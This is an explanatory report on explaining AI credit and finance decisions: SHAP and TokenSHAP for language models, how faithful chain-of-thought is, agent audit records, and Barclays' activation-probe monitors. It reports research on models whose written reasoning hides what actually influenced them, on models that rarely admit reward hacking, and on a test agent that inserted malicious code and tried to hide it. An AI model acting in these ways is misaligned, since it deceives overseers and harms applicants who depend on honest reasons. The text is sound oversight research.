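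A formula that everyone can read may still be unfair. Alcarva's logistic regression did not use sensitive attributes, but the approval rate of a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group was still only 0.67 times that of the comparison group. The neural network was worse, at 0.58. Giving some training cases more weight raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points on a scale of 100. The bank has to compare outcomes across many applicants to find such a gap, and it has to keep doing so because drift affects readable models too.

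## Do LIME and SHAP work for language models and AI agents?

Scorecards can replace boosted tree models, but firms use large language models for tasks that scorecards can't do, such as reading payslips or answering customers' letters. Some firms also use AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling other software, known as tools. LIME and SHAP need a list of features and a numerical output, and with a language model the analyst has to construct both.

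### From features to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To apply SHAP, an analyst can treat each token of the prompt as a feature, remove tokens and see how the response changes.

Removing words often produces text that nobody would write. If the prompt contains "The applicant has not missed a payment", deleting "missed" leaves a garbled sentence, and deleting "not" reverses the meaning. The attributions then partly reflect how the model handles garbled or false text, much as marginal SHAP relies on applicants who could not exist.

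The amount of computation also grows quickly. An exact Shapley calculation needs a new response from the model for every group of tokens, and each extra token doubles the number of groups. A prompt of 20 tokens has about a million groups, and a letter of 500 tokens has more than 10¹⁵⁰. An analyst can reduce the computation by treating whole sentences or documents as single features, but the explanation then can't show which words within them mattered.

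If the bank asks the model only for "approve" or "refuse", SHAP can divide the probability of "refuse" among the input tokens, but a three-paragraph assessment has no single number like this to divide. An agent's output is even harder to explain, because removing one word from the input may lead the agent to open a different file, which then changes every later step.

### How TokenSHAP works

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, turn a written response into a number by measuring how similar it is to the original response:

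1. The software splits the prompt into pieces, such as words, and stores the model's response to the full prompt.
2. It makes one shorter prompt for each piece, with only that piece missing, and can add a random sample of prompts with other combinations missing.
3. It sends each shorter prompt to the model and measures how similar the new response is to the original.
4. For each piece, it calculates the average similarity for prompts that contain the piece, minus the average for prompts that don't.
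5. It rescales the results so that users can compare them across prompts.

The similarity measure compares the words in the two responses, not their meaning, and gives rare words more weight. With plain word counts, "We should approve this loan" and "We should not approve this loan" score 0.91 out of 1, while "We should approve this loan" and "Lend her the money" score zero. A word that reversed the bank's decision could therefore get a low attribution. Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest developing better measures.

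TokenSHAP does not calculate exact Shapley values, even if it uses every combination of words, because it takes plain averages without Shapley's weights for groups of different sizes. As with LIME under equal weights, its results before rescaling match Shapley values when words interact only in pairs, but the meaning of a sentence often depends on more than two words at once.

In practice, TokenSHAP can try only a few combinations of words. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding random combinations improved accuracy only when the sample covered at least 40% of all possible combinations, which would take over 400,000 responses for a 20-word prompt. With a small sample, TokenSHAP mostly measures the effect of deleting one word at a time.

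The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they scored lower than the real ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when a language model rated the words. Random scores produced a difference of 0.017, although it should have been about zero, so much of TokenSHAP's result may be noise. The test also doesn't show whether TokenSHAP ranks the real words correctly.

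*TokenShapley* (2025) traces parts of a response to tokens in the documents supplied with the prompt. It calculates exact Shapley values quickly, but for a separate model that looks for similar passages. It improved the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11–23% on two benchmarks. The method could help an employee find the line in a bank statement that supports an answer, but it doesn't prove that the language model relied on that line.

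### The argument that no current method is enough

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that current explanation methods cannot meet the explainability requirements for language models in finance. They compare six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the United States, the UK and Hong Kong, and look at credit, trading and financial advice. Their technical evidence is that exact SHAP requires too much computation at the token level, that LIME's rankings vary between runs, and that models' written explanations leave out what influenced their outputs. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either better methods or limits on where firms use language models.

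The stronger objection is that the approximations for text are still poor. The amount of computation is a weaker objection than it looks, because lenders already use approximations for many models with ordinary features.

Guo and colleagues also cite an older figure that 72% of UK financial firms use AI, and they put US consumer credit at more than $5 trillion. These figures don't show how many lenders use a language model instead of a boosted tree model to make credit decisions.

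They consider six counterarguments, including hybrid systems and regulation based on outcomes. In a hybrid system for lending, a language model could extract the applicant's income, debts and missed payments from documents, and a scorecard could make the decision. This seems a strong counterargument for ordinary loans, because the applicant can check the extracted facts and an employee can read the scorecard. It doesn't help when the language model gives the advice or makes the decision. Under regulation based on outcomes, regulators would judge a system by its errors and effects, but a refused applicant still wouldn't get a reason.

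A lender may still be able to comply when SHAP fails, since a court may accept a counterfactual instead. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant in 19 of 20 runs, but in only 2 of 20 after the lender removes a missed payment from the file. That is good evidence that the missed payment mattered, and it takes only 40 runs. However, the lender has to suspect the missed payment first and remove every mention of it.

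### Why written reasons can mislead

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process checks it against the calculations behind the answer. For example, a loan file might include a branch manager's remark that he wouldn't lend to this customer. The model might refuse the loan because of the remark but write that the applicant has too much debt. If the applicant does have high debt, that explanation will be plausible even though it isn't the real reason.

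In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with prompts designed to bias their answers. In one version, the right answer to every example question was (A). Guo and colleagues report that only 1 of 426 biased outputs from the experiment named the feature that had biased it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that reordering the options changed the models' answers in up to 36% of cases, and that the written reasoning never mentioned the order.

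Another of their figures comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models disclosed their use of "reward hacks" less than 2% of the time. Reward hacks exploit flaws in how training scores answers. When the researchers instead put hints in ordinary multiple-choice questions, the models disclosed using them much more often.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 newer models with downloadable weights. He asked the models 498 questions with and without hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.

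| Study | Models | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning named the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Turpin and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young (2026) | DeepSeek-R1 | 75% |
| Young (2026) | All 12 models | 70% on average, from 40% to 90% |

The figure of 1 in 426 therefore no longer describes language models in general, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high in Young's test as in the earlier one. He suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of disclosure may explain this. The scoring method also matters, as Qwen3.5-27B scored 68% under Young's main method and 99% under his alternative.

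The reasoning also named some kinds of influence more often than others. It named a hint from a supposedly unauthorised source 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and the model's own supposed earlier answer 36% of the time. The branch manager's remark most resembles the professor's opinion.

A bank may see only the final answer, so its refusal letter could omit an influence that the model had mentioned in its reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 93% and zero.

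None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, and there are signs that their written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings don't measure the disclosure rate, but they are a reason not to assume that it keeps rising.

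Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's written reasoning omits a hint. Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and found that about 21.7% relied on it as an explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful by other measures, because the hint may influence the answer through the written steps. Models also mention hints more often when they can write more.

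This objection is fair as a point about faithfulness, but it doesn't help the applicant much. If the branch manager's remark made the model exaggerate her debt, the written steps may really have led to the refusal, but she still needs to know about the remark to challenge the refusal.

### Turning SHAP scores into prose

Some financial firms are experimenting with language models that explain another model's decisions. Evite and colleagues describe how the language model turns SHAP values into a short text for call-centre staff, relationship managers or compliance officers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes such a system in live anti-money-laundering work, where analysts may handle hundreds of alerts a day and SHAP charts slow them down.

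The text can be wrong because the SHAP values misrepresent what the model relied on or because the language model misreports those values. The second kind of error occurred in Pratama and Tseng's loan assessment, which reversed the direction of three features. Software can catch many such errors by comparing each feature and direction in the text with the stored SHAP values. A fixed template avoids most of them but reads less naturally.

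Asking a language model to explain a decision without SHAP values is riskier. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tests both uses on credit risk models and recommends keeping formal attribution methods as the main source of accountability. That seems right, because an auditor can recalculate an attribution but can't check a reason a language model guessed.

### Records of what an agent did

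Suppose an agent fetches an applicant's credit report, reads her payslips, runs a scoring model and drafts a refusal, which an employee approves. Most of this trace consists of events that the bank can record:

| Record | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, model version and settings | What the bank asked for and which model answered | Which parts of the prompt affected the answer |
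| Retrieved documents | What information the agent had | Whether it used that information |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, in what order, and what data came back | Why it chose those actions |
| Approvals | Who approved the refusal, when, and what was on their screen | Whether they checked it properly |

These records can expose errors that attributions cannot. If the agent requested the credit report of another customer with the same name, the tool call contains the wrong customer number.

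The surrounding software should write the records, since an agent's own account may be incomplete or false. *Rogue AI Agents*, an essay by a researcher who worked on Barclays' monitoring system, describes a UK government test in which standard security monitoring caught an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a software project and then hide what it had done.

The bank should also store every response in full. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, and a supplier may withdraw the version the bank used. US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and agents, so it doesn't specify how much of this a bank has to keep.

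### Reading a model's internal activity

Other methods look inside the model while it works. Mannix (2026) reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* that the bank has a research system of this kind for agents. The underlying paper is *Beyond the Black Box*, by two of the bank's researchers, Tatsat and Shater (2026).

Their system reads the language model's internal numbers, called activations, just before each action. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, converts the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Two simple classifiers, called probes, use these features to estimate whether the step requires a tool and how risky the next tool call would be. The bank could then let the action go ahead, send it for review or block it.

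Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent tasks and tested them on two models with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probes correctly predicted whether a step required a tool 75% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma. In a replay of 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. A lender could use such a probe to detect when an agent is about to recommend a refusal without fetching the credit report. But in the main test on GPT-OSS, the probe raised a false alarm on 23% of the steps that required no tool.

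The accuracy figures for risk are inflated because most of the tool calls were low-risk. The probe for GPT-OSS was right 90.3% of the time, but always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe detected 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

The features also bear little resemblance to reasons. Features that a language model had labelled "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language" were among the strongest signs that GPT-OSS required a tool. When Tatsat and Shater switched off the ten strongest features, the probe changed its answer in four of ten test steps. They point out that this shows what the probe relies on, not what causes the agent to act. Simpler probes that read the activations directly were more accurate on the main test data, but they don't show an auditor which features triggered a warning.

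*Rogue AI Agents* adds that the probes may partly pick up evidence that is already visible in the text, such as a request to change a password. It is still unclear whether they catch failures that ordinary monitoring misses. A bank that rents a closed model generally can't see its activations, so it has to leave this kind of monitoring to the supplier.
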